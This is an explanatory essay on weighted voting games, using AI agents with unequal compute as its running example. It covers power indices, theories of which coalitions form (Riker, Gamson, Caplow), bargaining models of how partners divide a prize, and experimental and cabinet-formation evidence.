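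The table does not cover every case. At quotas from 57 to 59, A is the strongest agent, but it has no veto, and it is not an apex agent because it cannot win with D alone. A large rival also changes the largest agent's position. A single large shareholder usually has the advantage when all the others are small, but Shapley and Shubik noted that when a company has two equally large shareholders, the small shareholders have more power per share than the large ones.

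### The cost of the calculation

Four agents have few enough possible coalitions to list by hand. Each additional agent doubles the number, so 20 agents have about a million and 40 have about a trillion. Listing every coalition is practical for a couple of dozen agents but not for many more. Aziz and Paterson cite a faster exact method for arbitrary weights, but its number of steps for n agents grows as n² × 2^(n/2), so it also becomes impractical for large groups.

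If the weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming is usually much quicker. It counts how many coalitions reach each total weight, without listing their members. For example, to find D's power at a quota of 51, it starts from the totals that A, B and C can reach, which are 0, 20, 24, 41, 44, 61, 65 and 85. D adds 15 units, so it is pivotal when the others have between 36 and 50. Two totals qualify, 41 from A alone and 44 from B and C together. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the method must also track the number of members in each coalition.

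The method saves time by combining coalitions with equal total weights. Only 51 whole-number totals lie below a quota of 51, however many agents there are. Aziz and Paterson give a running time of order n² × q for computing all the Banzhaf values, where n is the number of agents and q is the quota. Measuring weights in single processors instead of thousands of processors makes the quota a thousand times larger, so the calculation can take about a thousand times as long.

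No known method computes the exact Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf index quickly for every set of weights. Computing either one is "#P-complete", which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of difficult puzzles. Even checking whether an agent has any power is hard. An agent with one unit is pivotal only if some group of the others adds up to exactly one unit less than the quota. Looking for such a group is the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem in computer science. However, Zick and colleagues showed that there is a fast way to check whether all the agents have equal power.

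Sampling gives an approximate answer for large groups. The simplest method draws random orders of joining and counts how often each agent is pivotal. With 10,000 orders, the estimate of D's 1/6 will usually be within one percentage point. In *A Randomized Method for the Shapley Value for the Voting Game*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings developed a different random method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In their experiments, its error was always below 20 per cent and mostly below 5. Sampling orders works less well for very weak agents. If an agent is pivotal once in a million orders, 10,000 samples will probably make it look like a null agent.

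The calculation is also easy when the agents have only a few different amounts of compute, as they might if they all rented standard-sized machines. Agents of the same size are interchangeable, so the calculation only needs to count how many of each size are in a coalition. For n agents in k sizes, Aziz and Paterson's method takes on the order of nᵏ steps. A thousand agents in two sizes would need about a million steps, even though they could form more coalitions than any computer could list.

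## Predicting which agents join together to win a fixed prize

At a quota of 51, A, B, C and D have four minimal winning coalitions, and a power index doesn't predict which one will form. Predicting that requires an assumption about what agents want from their partners. The theories below differ in this assumption, and sometimes in whether they predict that the strongest agent will be among the winners.

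### Why winners drop members they don't need

William Riker's size principle (1962) holds that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, sets out the principle's assumptions. The contest is zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. The players are rational, which for Riker meant that they want to win. They have perfect information, and they can make side payments, giving others part of their gains in return for support.

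Suppose A, B and C have formed a coalition and promised C a tenth of the prize. Without C, A and B still have 65 units, so they can drop C, win anyway and divide its tenth between them. Side payments let them divide it so that both gain, but they need enough information to be sure that they can win without C. The same reasoning rules out any other coalition that can win without one of its members, which leaves only AB, AC, AD and BCD.

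In a strictly zero-sum contest, the prize shrinks as the coalition grows, because there are fewer losers to take from. If four agents stake one unit each, two winners can take two units from the others, three winners can take only one, and a coalition of all four gains nothing. A fixed prize doesn't shrink, but each extra member still takes a share. Riker concluded that in either case only the smallest winning coalitions would last. He allowed for larger coalitions where extra members add value up to some point. Martin Shubik, who refereed Riker's manuscript, thought that much of the analysis would hold even if the contest were not zero-sum.

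The argument for the principle is less rigorous than its wording suggests. Damiani describes it as a difficult verbal discussion rather than a proper theorem, and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory Riker was using, advised a publisher to reject the manuscript. After Robert Butterworth criticized the principle, *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (Shepsle, 1974) analyzed the general five-person game and supported the principle, but only under one particular theory of how such games end. Even if the principle correctly predicts the size of the winning coalition, it doesn't predict which agents will join. For example, if A and B agree to share the prize equally, C can offer A 60 per cent to switch, and D can then offer A 65 per cent.

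Experimental evidence supports the tendency to leave people out. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, had students divide 100 tokens in groups of three. When two votes were enough to pass a proposal, about 65 per cent of first proposals gave tokens to only one partner, and most of the others included everyone. In the last ten of each student's 30 games, the proportion with one partner was at least 76 per cent, so the students seem to have become more willing to leave someone out as they gained experience.

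### When a larger margin is worth having

Riker expected coalitions to be larger when information was poor. In his example, 101 players need a majority of 51. Two loyal blocs have 48 players each and the other five players are independent, so each bloc has to recruit three independents without knowing who has accepted an offer. If each independent accepts with a probability of 80 per cent, a bloc that approaches three of them gets all three 51 per cent of the time. A bloc that approaches four gets at least three 82 per cent of the time, and one that approaches all five does so 94 per cent of the time.

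Damiani objects that Riker never explained why a bloc wouldn't make better offers to three independents instead. If better terms raised the chance of acceptance to 95 per cent, three offers would succeed 86 per cent of the time, slightly more often than four offers on the original terms. Poor information is a reason to spend more on support, but not necessarily on extra members.

In the four-agent example, uncertainty about compute and uncertainty about loyalty call for different precautions. The table shows how far each minimal winning coalition exceeds the threshold for winning.

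| Coalition | Total weight | Units above the quota | Loss it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 56 | 5 | 8.9% |
| BCD | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| AC | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| AB | 65 | 14 | 21.5% |

If every agent has 10 per cent less compute than it claimed, AD fails and the other three coalitions still win. A can protect itself against this shortfall by choosing C instead of D, without adding another agent.

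Disloyalty is harder to guard against, because a minimal winning coalition no longer wins if any member leaves. A could include both C and D, since it needs only one of them to stay, but the second partner would also take a share of the prize. If agents share in proportion to compute, A gets 73 per cent of the prize with D alone and 54 per cent with both C and D. Suppose each partner independently has a 10 per cent chance of deserting, and A's share is fixed in advance. A can then expect 66 per cent of the prize with D alone, but only 53 per cent with both. Including both gives A a larger expected share only if each partner's chance of deserting is above about 36 per cent.

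Uncertainty also makes the size principle hard to refute, because a defender can blame any oversized coalition on poor information. Riker responded by checking whether leaders who clearly had more support than they needed tried to shed some. He pointed to the United States after the War of 1812, when the Federalist Party virtually disappeared and nearly everyone claimed to belong to the one remaining party. In Riker's account, Andrew Jackson took over this oversized coalition in 1829 and shrank it by expelling members and confronting opponents. A few episodes chosen by the theory's author are weak evidence. A researcher could test the principle better with AI agents, by telling every agent the exact weights and seeing whether oversized coalitions still form.

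### Minimal and least-weight coalitions

Riker knew that members could have different weights, but his main analysis treats them as equal. With equal weights, a winning coalition with the fewest members also has the least weight. With unequal weights, a winning coalition can have the fewest members without having the least weight. In the example, AB, AC and AD have the fewest members of the four minimal winning coalitions, but only AD has the least weight.

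If all weights are positive, every least-weight winning coalition is minimal, because a coalition that could win without one of its members would be lighter if it dropped that member. A minimal coalition doesn't always have the least weight, as the other three coalitions show. Predicting that the least-weight coalition will form therefore narrows the example's four minimal coalitions to one.

The more precise forecast depends on information that doesn't affect which groups can win. In the equivalent game with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3, all four minimal winning coalitions have the same total weight. A theory that singles out AD must therefore explain why agents would care about their partners' actual compute as well as about which groups can reach the quota.

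### Choosing the lightest sufficient partner

The sociologist William Gamson supplied such a reason in 1961. He proposed that people expect the members of a coalition to share its gains in proportion to what they contribute. If agent i has weight wᵢ and coalition S has total weight w(S), i expects a share of

wᵢ / w(S)

An agent's weight is the same in every coalition, so it expects the largest share from the lightest winning coalition that will accept it. The expected shares in the example are as follows.

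| Coalition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 73% | – | – | 27% |
| BCD | – | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| AC | 67% | – | 33% | – |
| AB | 63% | 37% | – | – |

A and D each do best with the other, so they join together. B and C would both do best in BCD, but they can't form it without D, which expects 27 per cent with A and only 25 per cent in BCD.

*Gamson's law and hedonic games* (Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber, 2007) treats Gamson's theory as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about which coalition it belongs to. The least-weight winning coalition is stable in such a game because every other winning coalition is at least as heavy, so none of its members can get a larger share elsewhere. This is an advantage in the four-player apex game, where sharing by a standard power index leaves no coalition stable, while proportional sharing gives A a reason to stay with D.

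But D expects a share only 1.4 percentage points larger with A than with B and C, so B and C could win D over by giving up slightly more than that between them. A could then raise its own offer. Gamson's prediction is therefore only as reliable as its assumption that agents accept proportional shares without bargaining.

### When strength leads to exclusion

Gamson's theory predicts that A would be left out of the winning coalition if it gained a few units of compute. AD is lighter than BCD only while A has less than the 44 units that B and C have combined. Suppose A has 45 and the quota stays at 51. A is still an apex agent, but AD now weighs 60 and BCD still weighs 59. D expects 25.0 per cent of the prize from joining A and 25.4 per cent from joining B and C, so the three smaller agents join together and A gets nothing. The prediction is the same if A has any whole number of units from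 45 to 50, but at 51 A can win alone.

The extra compute hurts A because it raises the share A expects without making A more useful to D. A could avoid exclusion by accepting less than its proportional share, but the theory assumes it won't.

Theodore Caplow explained the exclusion of strong players differently in 1956. His theory concerns groups of three (triads) whose members want to control one another. Shenoy put the theory into mathematical form in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978). A member of a winning coalition controls everyone outside it and any weaker partner inside it. Strengths add, so two members can together overcome a third who is stronger than either.

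Caplow predicted that with weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players would combine. Either would be subordinate in a coalition with the strongest, but together they are equals and both control the strongest. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the weakest player would be the junior partner whichever player it joined, so it can join either. The middle player has good reason to prefer a coalition with the weakest, which it would dominate. Caplow predicted that the weakest would join one of the other two, but did not say which.

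The strongest player isn't always at risk of being left out. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the two weaker players together can only match the strongest, so Caplow expected the strongest to find a partner. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest outweighs the other two combined and doesn't need a partner.

Gamson's theory agrees with Caplow's about the triad of 3, 2 and 2. It is more specific about 4, 3 and 2, predicting that the two weaker players will join because their combined weight of 5 is the smallest that can win. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested this triad, among others, in 1957. In their board game, each player moved by a die roll multiplied by the player's weight, so the strongest would win unless the other two combined. In 90 games with this triad, the two weaker players formed a coalition 59 times, the strongest and weakest 20 times, and the two strongest 9 times. The other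 two games had no coalition.

The weakest player was in 79 of the 88 coalitions, as Caplow's theory predicts. Gamson's theory also explains why the weakest player preferred the middle player to the strongest. The result is hard to explain by power alone, because any two players could win, so all three had equal power and each pair should have formed about 29 times. In some later experiments with the same kind of triad, the two weaker players joined together, but in others all three pairs formed about equally often and split the prize equally. The results may have differed because some players judged their position by their weights and others noticed that any two of them could win.

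Shenoy's version of Caplow's theory also covers larger groups. It divides the number of others each agent controls by the total for all agents. In AD, A controls the other three and D controls B and C, so their values are 3/5 and 2/5. A and its partner also get 3/5 and 2/5 in AB and AC. In BCD, B controls three agents, C controls two and D controls one, so their values are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

A coalition is unstable if some other coalition would make all of its own members better off. AB is unstable because B would get 1/2 in BCD instead of 2/5 with A, and C and D would get something instead of nothing. BCD is also unstable, because C or D can do better with A. AC and AD are stable, because A's partner has no better option and A gets 3/5 with anyone. This version of the theory therefore predicts that A joins with C or D, and that B, the second strongest agent, is always left out.

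### Having more to fall back on

An agent with plenty of compute may also earn something without a coalition, for example by running smaller jobs on its own hardware. In bargaining theory, a player's disagreement value is what it gets if talks fail. Miller and colleagues studied how this value affects which players get into a coalition.

In one bargaining model, a randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a prize of 1. If too few players accept, either talks continue with another randomly chosen proposer, or they end and each player gets its fallback payoff. In one example, three players have fallbacks of 0, 0 and 1/2, and each failed proposal has a one-in-three chance of ending the talks. A player accepts any offer at least as large as what it expects to get by refusing, so that is the least a proposer must offer to win its vote.

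When two votes are enough, the price is 1/4 for each player with no fallback and 1/3 for the third player. The first two always choose each other because they are cheaper. The third player is in the winning coalition only when it makes the proposal, which happens a third of the time, and it then keeps 3/4. Its expected payoff is

1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

and the other two expect 3/8 each. The price of the third player's vote follows from this. If it refuses an offer, it has a two-in-three chance of going on to another round worth 1/4 and a one-in-three chance of getting its fallback:

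2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

Under unanimity, nobody can leave the third player out. If rᵢ is player i's fallback and there are n players, each can expect

rᵢ + (1 − Σr)/n

where Σr is the sum of all the fallbacks. In other words, everyone gets their fallback plus an equal share of what the agreement adds. The third player then expects 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. More generally, Miller and colleagues proved that when agreement is immediate and the rule requires less than unanimity, the player with the largest fallback never has the highest expected payoff. A majority can even reach an agreement that leaves everyone worse off than a breakdown, including those who voted for it. A player might accept such a deal because refusing it could mean being left out of the next one.

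The experiment compared the two rules among 240 students. After each failed proposal, there was a one-in-three chance that talks would end. The table shows the expected payoff in theory and the average actual payoff for the player with the largest fallback.

| Fallbacks, in tokens | Rule | Predicted for the strongest | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 24 | 30.4 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 53 | 44.2 |
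| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 25 | 28.5 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 73 | 58.7 |

Exclusion happened largely as predicted. In one majority-rule treatment, two players had no fallback and the third had a fallback of 60 tokens. When a player without a fallback made the proposal, 59 per cent of proposals gave tokens only to the other player without one, 6 per cent gave tokens only to the strongest player, and the rest included both. The strongest player lost less income than predicted, averaging 28.5 tokens compared with 33.1 for each of the others. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the strongest player's disadvantage was not statistically significant.

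Under unanimity, the player with a fallback of 60 tokens could veto any proposal that excluded it. It averaged 58.7 tokens, while the others averaged 12.3, but it could have secured slightly more, 60, by rejecting every proposal until talks broke down. Other players offered it only 51 tokens on average, and 38 per cent of first proposals passed, compared with 79 per cent under majority rule.

These players had one vote each, so the result doesn't carry over directly to agents with unequal weights. At a quota of 51, B can replace A only by recruiting both C and D. By the model's logic, B should leave A out only if A demands a larger share of the prize than C and D combined. A should therefore be able to demand more than a player whom a single rival can replace. At a quota of 60, A has a veto, so a larger fallback should help it, as it does under unanimity.

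### Telling the theories apart

Finding A in the winning coalition would be consistent with the size principle, Gamson's theory and Caplow's theory. It is more informative to change the agents' compute without changing which coalitions can win. The table lists the coalitions each theory allows when the quota stays at 51.

| Compute of A, B, C and D | Size principle (no surplus members) | Gamson | Caplow, in Shenoy's version |
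|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 24, 20, 15 | AB, AC, AD, BCD | AD | AC, AD |
| 41, 24, 20, 22 | AB, AC, AD, BCD | AC | AC, AD |
| 47, 24, 20, 15 | AB, AC, AD, BCD | BCD | AC, AD |

Raising D from 15 units to 22 makes C the lightest partner. If A then switches from D to C, this supports Gamson's theory, because D's extra compute doesn't change what A and D can do together. If A instead chooses C and D about equally often in all three cases, Caplow's theory fits better. If A chooses B as often as C or D, the agents are probably treating the three smaller ones as interchangeable, as the power indices do. A coalition of three that would still win without one of its members would count against the size principle, provided every agent knew the weights and had no reason to doubt the others' loyalty.

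The most useful test may be to raise A from 41 units to 47. Gamson's theory predicts that A would go from receiving the largest share of the prize to receiving nothing, while Caplow's predicts no change. Researchers would need to repeat each test and vary the agents' names and their order, in case an agent favors the first partner listed.

A test of the effect of a fallback would keep each agent's compute the same and promise A a payment if talks fail. Gamson's and Caplow's theories give no reason for the coalition to change. The bargaining model of Miller and colleagues implies that B, C and D will form a coalition without A once the payment leads A to demand too large a share of the prize. If the quota were 60, they could not win without A, and the same payment should get A a better deal.

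## Predicting how the partners share the prize

If A and D form a coalition, they can divide the prize in at least three plausible ways. Sharing by compute, as Gamson assumed, gives A 73 per cent and D 27. Sharing by Shapley–Shubik power gives A 75 per cent and D 25, because A's index of 1/2 is three times D's 1/6. Sharing by the smallest whole-number weights that describe the same game (2, 1, 1 and 1, with a quota of 3) gives A 67 per cent and D 33.

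These predictions are close together for AD, but they differ more for other coalitions.

| Rule | AB | AC | AD | BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 63/37 | 67/33 | 73/27 | 41/34/25 |
| Shapley–Shubik power | 75/25 | 75/25 | 75/25 | 33/33/33 |
| Smallest whole-number weights | 67/33 | 67/33 | 67/33 | 33/33/33 |

Gamson's prediction that A picks the lightest partner depends on the shares in the first row, where A gets the most with D. Under the smallest whole-number weights, A gets two thirds with any partner, so it has no reason to prefer D. B, C and D have no preference either, because each gets a third in any minimal winning coalition it joins.

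Sharing by power has a different problem. D gets 25 per cent with A but would get 33 with B and C, so A has to pay D at least a third to keep it. Suppose each agent has a fixed price, and the prices in every minimal winning coalition add up to exactly the whole prize:

a + b = a + c = a + d = b + c + d = 1

An agent in the winning coalition must then get 1/3 of the prize if it is B, C or D, and 2/3 if it is A. Game theorists call the four resulting divisions the main simple solution. With these shares, no agent can get more by moving to another of the four coalitions.

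Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere make an economic argument for such shares in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (2005). If several small players can replace a large one, they should together get as much for joining as the large one would. C and D can together take A's place alongside B, so A should get twice as much for joining as C or D.

### The advantage of making the offer

None of these rules accounts for who makes the offer. The standard model that does is David Baron and John Ferejohn's, published in 1989, and the bargaining model with fallbacks in the previous section is a variant of it.

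Suppose three agents have equal weight, any two can decide, and none has a fallback. As in that variant, a randomly chosen agent proposes how to divide a prize of 1. But here talks never break down, so a refusal always leads to another draw, which may pick the same agent again. There is no discounting, so the prize is worth as much later as it is now.

A vote again costs what its owner would expect from refusing. After a refusal, all three are back in the same position with the whole prize still to divide, so each can expect 1/3. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it pays one partner 1/3, gives the other agent nothing and keeps 2/3. Each agent's expected payoff before the draw is

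1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3

The first term is the agent's payoff from proposing. The second is its payoff from being picked as the partner. Another agent proposes two thirds of the time and picks it in half of those cases. The total equals the 1/3 that each agent expected from refusing, so the reasoning is consistent.

The result depends on agents using the same strategy in every round, whatever happened earlier. Without that assumption, Baron and Ferejohn found many other possible divisions. The shares also depend on how much value the prize loses with delay. If it lost a tenth of its value with each refusal, the proposer would offer 0.3 for a vote and keep 0.7.

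The same method works for A, B, C and D. Suppose that A has a 2/5 chance of proposing in each round and the others have 1/5 each, in proportion to the smallest whole-number weights. Their expected shares of the prize are also 2/5 and 1/5, and these are the smallest shares they will accept in return for their votes. When A proposes a coalition with D, it offers D 20 per cent of the prize and keeps 80. When D proposes a coalition with A, it offers A 40 per cent and keeps 60. The same coalition can therefore divide the prize 80/20 or 40/60, and in the second case D, with 15 units, gets more than A, with 41.

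A's average payoff depends much less on the procedure. If all four agents are equally likely to propose, A still expects 2/5 of the prize, because it makes fewer offers but the others invite it more often. But the others leave A out 40 per cent of the time when its chance of proposing is 2/5, and 25 per cent of the time when it is 1/4.

Average payoffs don't always match the weights this closely. In *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, Montero derives a test for whether they will when each agent's chance of proposing is proportional to its weight. It must be possible to assign probabilities to the least-weight winning coalitions so that every agent is equally likely to be in the one that forms. If A, B, C and D have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, this works when AB, AC and AD each have a probability of 20 per cent and BCD has a probability of 40 per cent. Each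 agent then has a 60 per cent chance of being in the winning coalition.

At quotas from 57 to 59, A and D can no longer win as a pair, and the smallest whole-number weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1 with a quota of 5. Montero solved this game. If shares were proportional to the weights, A, B, C and D would average 37.5, 25, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the prize. The model gives them about 36, 29, 29 and 7. A and D each need B or C as a partner, so B and C can demand a larger share, while no agent competes for D.

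At a quota of 60, A has a veto and needs only B or C. In the model, A gets almost the whole prize if the agents lose little by delaying, because B and C can undercut each other and neither can replace A. Splitting the prize in proportion to compute would give A only about two thirds.

How often this matters depends on the group. Montero calculated that the model predicted proportional average payoffs for about 69 per cent of the legislatures in a dataset covering 14 countries from 1946 to 2001. The figure was 100 per cent for Austria and Australia but 28 per cent for Italy.

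### Knowing who proposes next

A proposer gets even more if the agents know who will make the next offer, as Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*. Suppose three equal agents have at most three rounds, always learn one round ahead who will propose, and all get nothing if every proposal fails.

In the last round, the proposer can take the whole prize because the others have nothing to wait for. In the round before, at least one agent knows it will not make the last offer and so expects nothing. The proposer can get that agent's vote by offering it almost nothing, and take the prize. The same is true in the first round, so the first proposer gets everything.

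By the same reasoning, D, which has the least compute of the four unequal agents, could in theory take the whole prize if it proposes first. If A is next to propose, B and C expect to get nothing by waiting, so D can win with their support. If B is next, A expects to get nothing, so D can win with A's support.

Partial information has a smaller effect. If the agents learn only that one particular agent will not propose next, the first of three equal proposers can expect 55/72 of the prize (about 76 per cent), compared with 67 per cent without any advance information.

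Other procedures change the division. In *Demand Bargaining and Proportional Payoffs in Legislatures*, the parties take turns, from largest to smallest, stating what they want instead of responding to a complete offer. In games like the one with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the first parties able to win together form the coalition and share the prize in proportion to their weights. A and B would therefore split it 67/33, with no bonus for going first. Britz and Gersbach find in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that if agents can amend a proposal before voting on it, delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

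### How governments divide ministries

Real coalition governments don't seem to follow the Baron–Ferejohn model very closely. In postwar Western Europe, parties have tended to receive ministries in proportion to the seats they brought to the coalition, a pattern known as Gamson's law. This is puzzling because extra seats should help a party only if they give it more ways to form a majority. Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, call this mismatch the "portfolio allocation paradox". According to Montero, they found that the smallest whole-number weights helped explain which parties got into government, while seats explained how those parties divided the ministries.

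But the evidence for Gamson's law comes largely from one region. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, compared four sets of coalition cabinets. In 344 cabinets from the 14 Western European countries that researchers usually study, the prime minister's party got a slightly smaller share of portfolios than its seats would suggest. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared parties within the same country or cabinet.

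The other three sets were 476 cabinets from 57 other postwar democracies, 285 from interwar Europe and 111 from Indian states. In all three, the prime minister's party got significantly more than expected from its seats. The prime minister usually comes from the party that put the coalition together, so this result is consistent with a proposer's advantage. Bormann and colleagues leave open why postwar Western Europe is different.

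### Choosing partners before dividing the prize

Gamson's law may hold because parties commit to a coalition first and negotiate over ministries afterwards. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) tested this in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, with 432 students at the University of Valencia. Each student negotiated ten times over how to divide 100 points, in groups of five or seven.

The groups of five were divided into parties of one, two and two members, and the groups of seven into parties of one, one, two and three. Each party had one vote per member, and a majority of votes could decide. A randomly chosen member negotiated for each party, which then split its points equally among its members. The four-party version is the same game as the one with A, B, C and D, with the party of three as the apex agent.

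The negotiators made offers on screen in no fixed order. They could propose divisions during the first minute but could not accept any until the second. The three treatments differed in whether negotiators could also commit to a coalition before agreeing on a division. Once enough parties had committed, only they could continue to negotiate, and none of them could leave.

| When parties could commit to a coalition | Weight of pivotality | Weight of proportionality | Minimal winning coalitions |
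|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 37% | 73% |
| From the second minute | 51% | 37% | 77% |
| From the start | 19% | 69% | 91% |

The weights show how closely the shares of successful proposers followed two predictions. The pivotality prediction was the main simple solution, which gives 67 points to a party with three votes and 33 to a party with one. The proportionality prediction divided the points by votes, giving the same parties 75 and 25. The two weights don't add up to 100 per cent because the statistical model estimated them separately.

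When parties could never commit to a coalition, the difference between 54 and 37 per cent was not statistically significant, so pivotality may not have mattered more than proportionality. The shift towards proportionality when parties could commit from the start is much clearer. The median division was then 2.3 percentage points from proportional shares, compared with 9.0 when they could never commit.

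The change happens because a commitment removes the threat to leave. Suppose the party of three demands 75 points in a coalition with a party of one. If they haven't committed, the small party can turn to the other two parties, which could offer it a third of the prize. Once they have committed, neither can get anything without the other, so the small party can no longer turn elsewhere. The large party can then argue for an equal share per member, which gives it 75 points and its partner 25. It can also hold out longer without the risk of being replaced. Negotiations that included a coalition commitment took about 42 seconds longer.

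Small parties had a reason to give up this threat. In the four-party game, a party of one could hope for a third of the prize if it got into the winning coalition, but because the others might leave it out, it could expect only a sixth on average. Committing early gave it about a quarter with no risk of exclusion. Students seem to have learned this with experience. A third of the groups that could commit from the start did so in their first negotiation, and all of them did so from the seventh onwards.

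The timing of the option to commit to a coalition mattered as much as the option itself. When negotiators could not commit until the second minute, only 24 per cent of negotiations included a coalition commitment. By then, a negotiator could respond to a proposed coalition by offering one of its members a specific share, which that member could accept immediately.

Committing to a coalition first also reduced the advantage of making the offer. Without a commitment, the party whose proposal succeeded got about 5.7 points more, relative to its predicted share, than those who accepted. After a commitment, the gap was only about 1.7 points.

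The results for early commitment are close to the estimates for real governments. Kamm and Siegenthaler cite a study of 14 Western European countries by Paul Warwick and James Druckman, which put the weight of seat shares at 63 to 71 per cent and the weight of pivotality at 14 to 26 per cent. Italian parties committed early between 1948 and 1992, first forming a coalition to choose a prime minister, who then negotiated over ministries. Parties can also commit before an election, and *The Logic of Gamson's Law* (Carroll and Cox, 2007) extends the standard bargaining models to include such pacts.

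The experiment shows that timing can produce the pattern when everything else stays the same, but the similarity doesn't prove that timing explains Gamson's law. Gary Cox (2021) gets mostly proportional shares from a model in which no negotiator has a built-in advantage and every group that could deprive the coalition of its majority takes part in the bargaining, including factions within parties.

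The result may not carry over fully to compute. Each vote in the experiment belonged to a person, so dividing the prize in proportion to votes also divided it equally among people. A's 41 units of compute are not 41 people entitled to equal shares. Committing to each other first would weaken D's threat to join B and C, but A and D would not necessarily divide the prize 73/27. D could still argue for half on the grounds that neither can now win without the other.

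### When strength is hard to judge

The Baron–Ferejohn model also assumes that agents can work out what they would get if they refused an offer. Agranov and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the calculation longer. Students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Irvine, negotiated in groups of three with equal votes, in games with one, two or three rounds.

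In the one-round game, if the proposal failed, the proposer and one other player would each get 5 per cent of the prize and the third player would get 90. The other player with 5 would obviously accept a smaller share than the player with 90. The two-round game had the same fallback shares, but there the player with 90 would accept the smaller share, because if the first proposal failed, the next proposer could win the first proposer's vote with only 5 per cent and leave the player with 90 out. The three-round games had no fallback shares, so the players had to work out their strength from the order of proposals alone.

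In theory, when everyone knew who would propose next, the first proposer should have received at least 95 per cent of the prize in every version. The first proposer's average share was always below 75 per cent and fell as the number of rounds increased. In the three-round games, it was about 50 per cent at Caltech and between 41 and 44 per cent at Irvine. Telling the Irvine students who would propose next made no clear difference, even though in theory the first proposer should then have received everything.

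Equal splits were much more common in the longer games, rising from 22 per cent of agreements in the one-round games to 52 per cent in the three-round games at Caltech, and from 13 to 81 per cent at Irvine. Some of these splits divided the prize among all three players, and others between only two, leaving the third with nothing.

The students' votes suggest that they relied on fairness when they couldn't calculate. In the one-round game, the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on whether students accepted it. In the three-round games, they were more likely to reject unequal offers, and the Irvine students no longer showed any sign of knowing whether their position was strong. If the students had a general dislike of inequality, it should have affected their votes in the one-round game too.

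Many proposers also misjudged their partners. In the two-round game at Irvine, almost two thirds of the offers to a single partner went to the more expensive one. But offering an equal split was not usually a mistake. Given how the others voted, proposers at Caltech would have earned the most by keeping 76 per cent in the one-round game and 53 per cent in the three-round game, and the figures at Irvine were 73 and 51 per cent.

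A program can work through three rounds almost instantly, so complexity may affect AI agents less. But an agent that calculates correctly still has to make offers its partners will accept, and they may not know they are weak. Whether they accept also depends on what they regard as an equal split, which between A and D is 50/50 if they count agents and 73/27 if they count units of compute.

### Who proposes and what comes first

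Before predicting the shares, it therefore helps to find out who can make an offer and whether the others know whose turn is next. A system that asks agents for proposals in a fixed rotation gives the current proposer more power than one that picks proposers at random, at least if the agents can reason several steps ahead. In the game that Bachrach and colleagues designed for AI agents, the proposer is random and each offer names both a team and a division of the prize, so the Baron–Ferejohn model is a natural starting point.

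The split also depends on what the agents commit to first. If a platform fixes the members of a team before they agree on payment, D can no longer use B and C to get a better deal from A. If the agents accept a team and a split together, D keeps that leverage until it has agreed on its share. D would therefore do best to make the offer itself or, if it can't, to insist on knowing its share before it joins.

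## Comparing the predictions with how AI agents behave

Before language models could negotiate, researchers tested simpler programs in weighted voting games, at first by having them bargain with people. In *How to Form Winning Coalitions in Mixed Human-Computer Settings* (Zick, Gal and colleagues, 2017), a program won larger shares than people won when playing one another, and people accepted its offers just as often. *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment and compared several programs.

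### People and programs at the same table

Each game had five players with weights from 1 to 9, a quota of 10 and a prize of 100 points. Everyone could see the weights, which added up to between 13 and 17. Each proposer was chosen at random, as in the Baron–Ferejohn model, and every member of a proposed coalition had to accept. The game ended without a prize after three failed proposals, but the players didn't know this.

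Mash and colleagues recorded 343 proposals among 111 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They then trained a statistical model to predict whether a player would accept an offer, based on both sides' weights, shares, and power as measured by one of several indices. They scored each version by how often it gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing would score 0.5.

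The choice of index made almost no difference. An extended version of the Deegan–Packel index did best, at 0.721. Shapley–Shubik scored 0.719, and Banzhaf and the original Deegan–Packel both scored 0.717. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between batches of test data, which was about 0.09. Mash and colleagues did not report results for a version with weights and shares but no index, so it is unclear how much any index helped.

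The extended index depends on who proposes. It keeps the Deegan–Packel method but counts only winning coalitions that include the proposer and in which every other member is needed to win, and it divides the prize by weight, as Gamson assumed. If A proposes at a quota of 51, the coalitions are AB, AC and AD, and the index gives A 68 per cent, B 12, C 11 and D 9. If D proposes, the coalitions are AD and BCD, and D's value rises to 26 per cent while A's falls to 37. B and D get different values when A proposes, even though either can replace the other in any coalition.

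Each program used these predictions to choose the offer with the highest expected gain, which is the proposer's share multiplied by the chance that every partner accepts. For example, if D has a 60 per cent chance of accepting 25 points and an 85 per cent chance of accepting 35, A should offer 35, because its expected gain is then about 55 points (65 × 0.85) instead of 45 (75 × 0.6).

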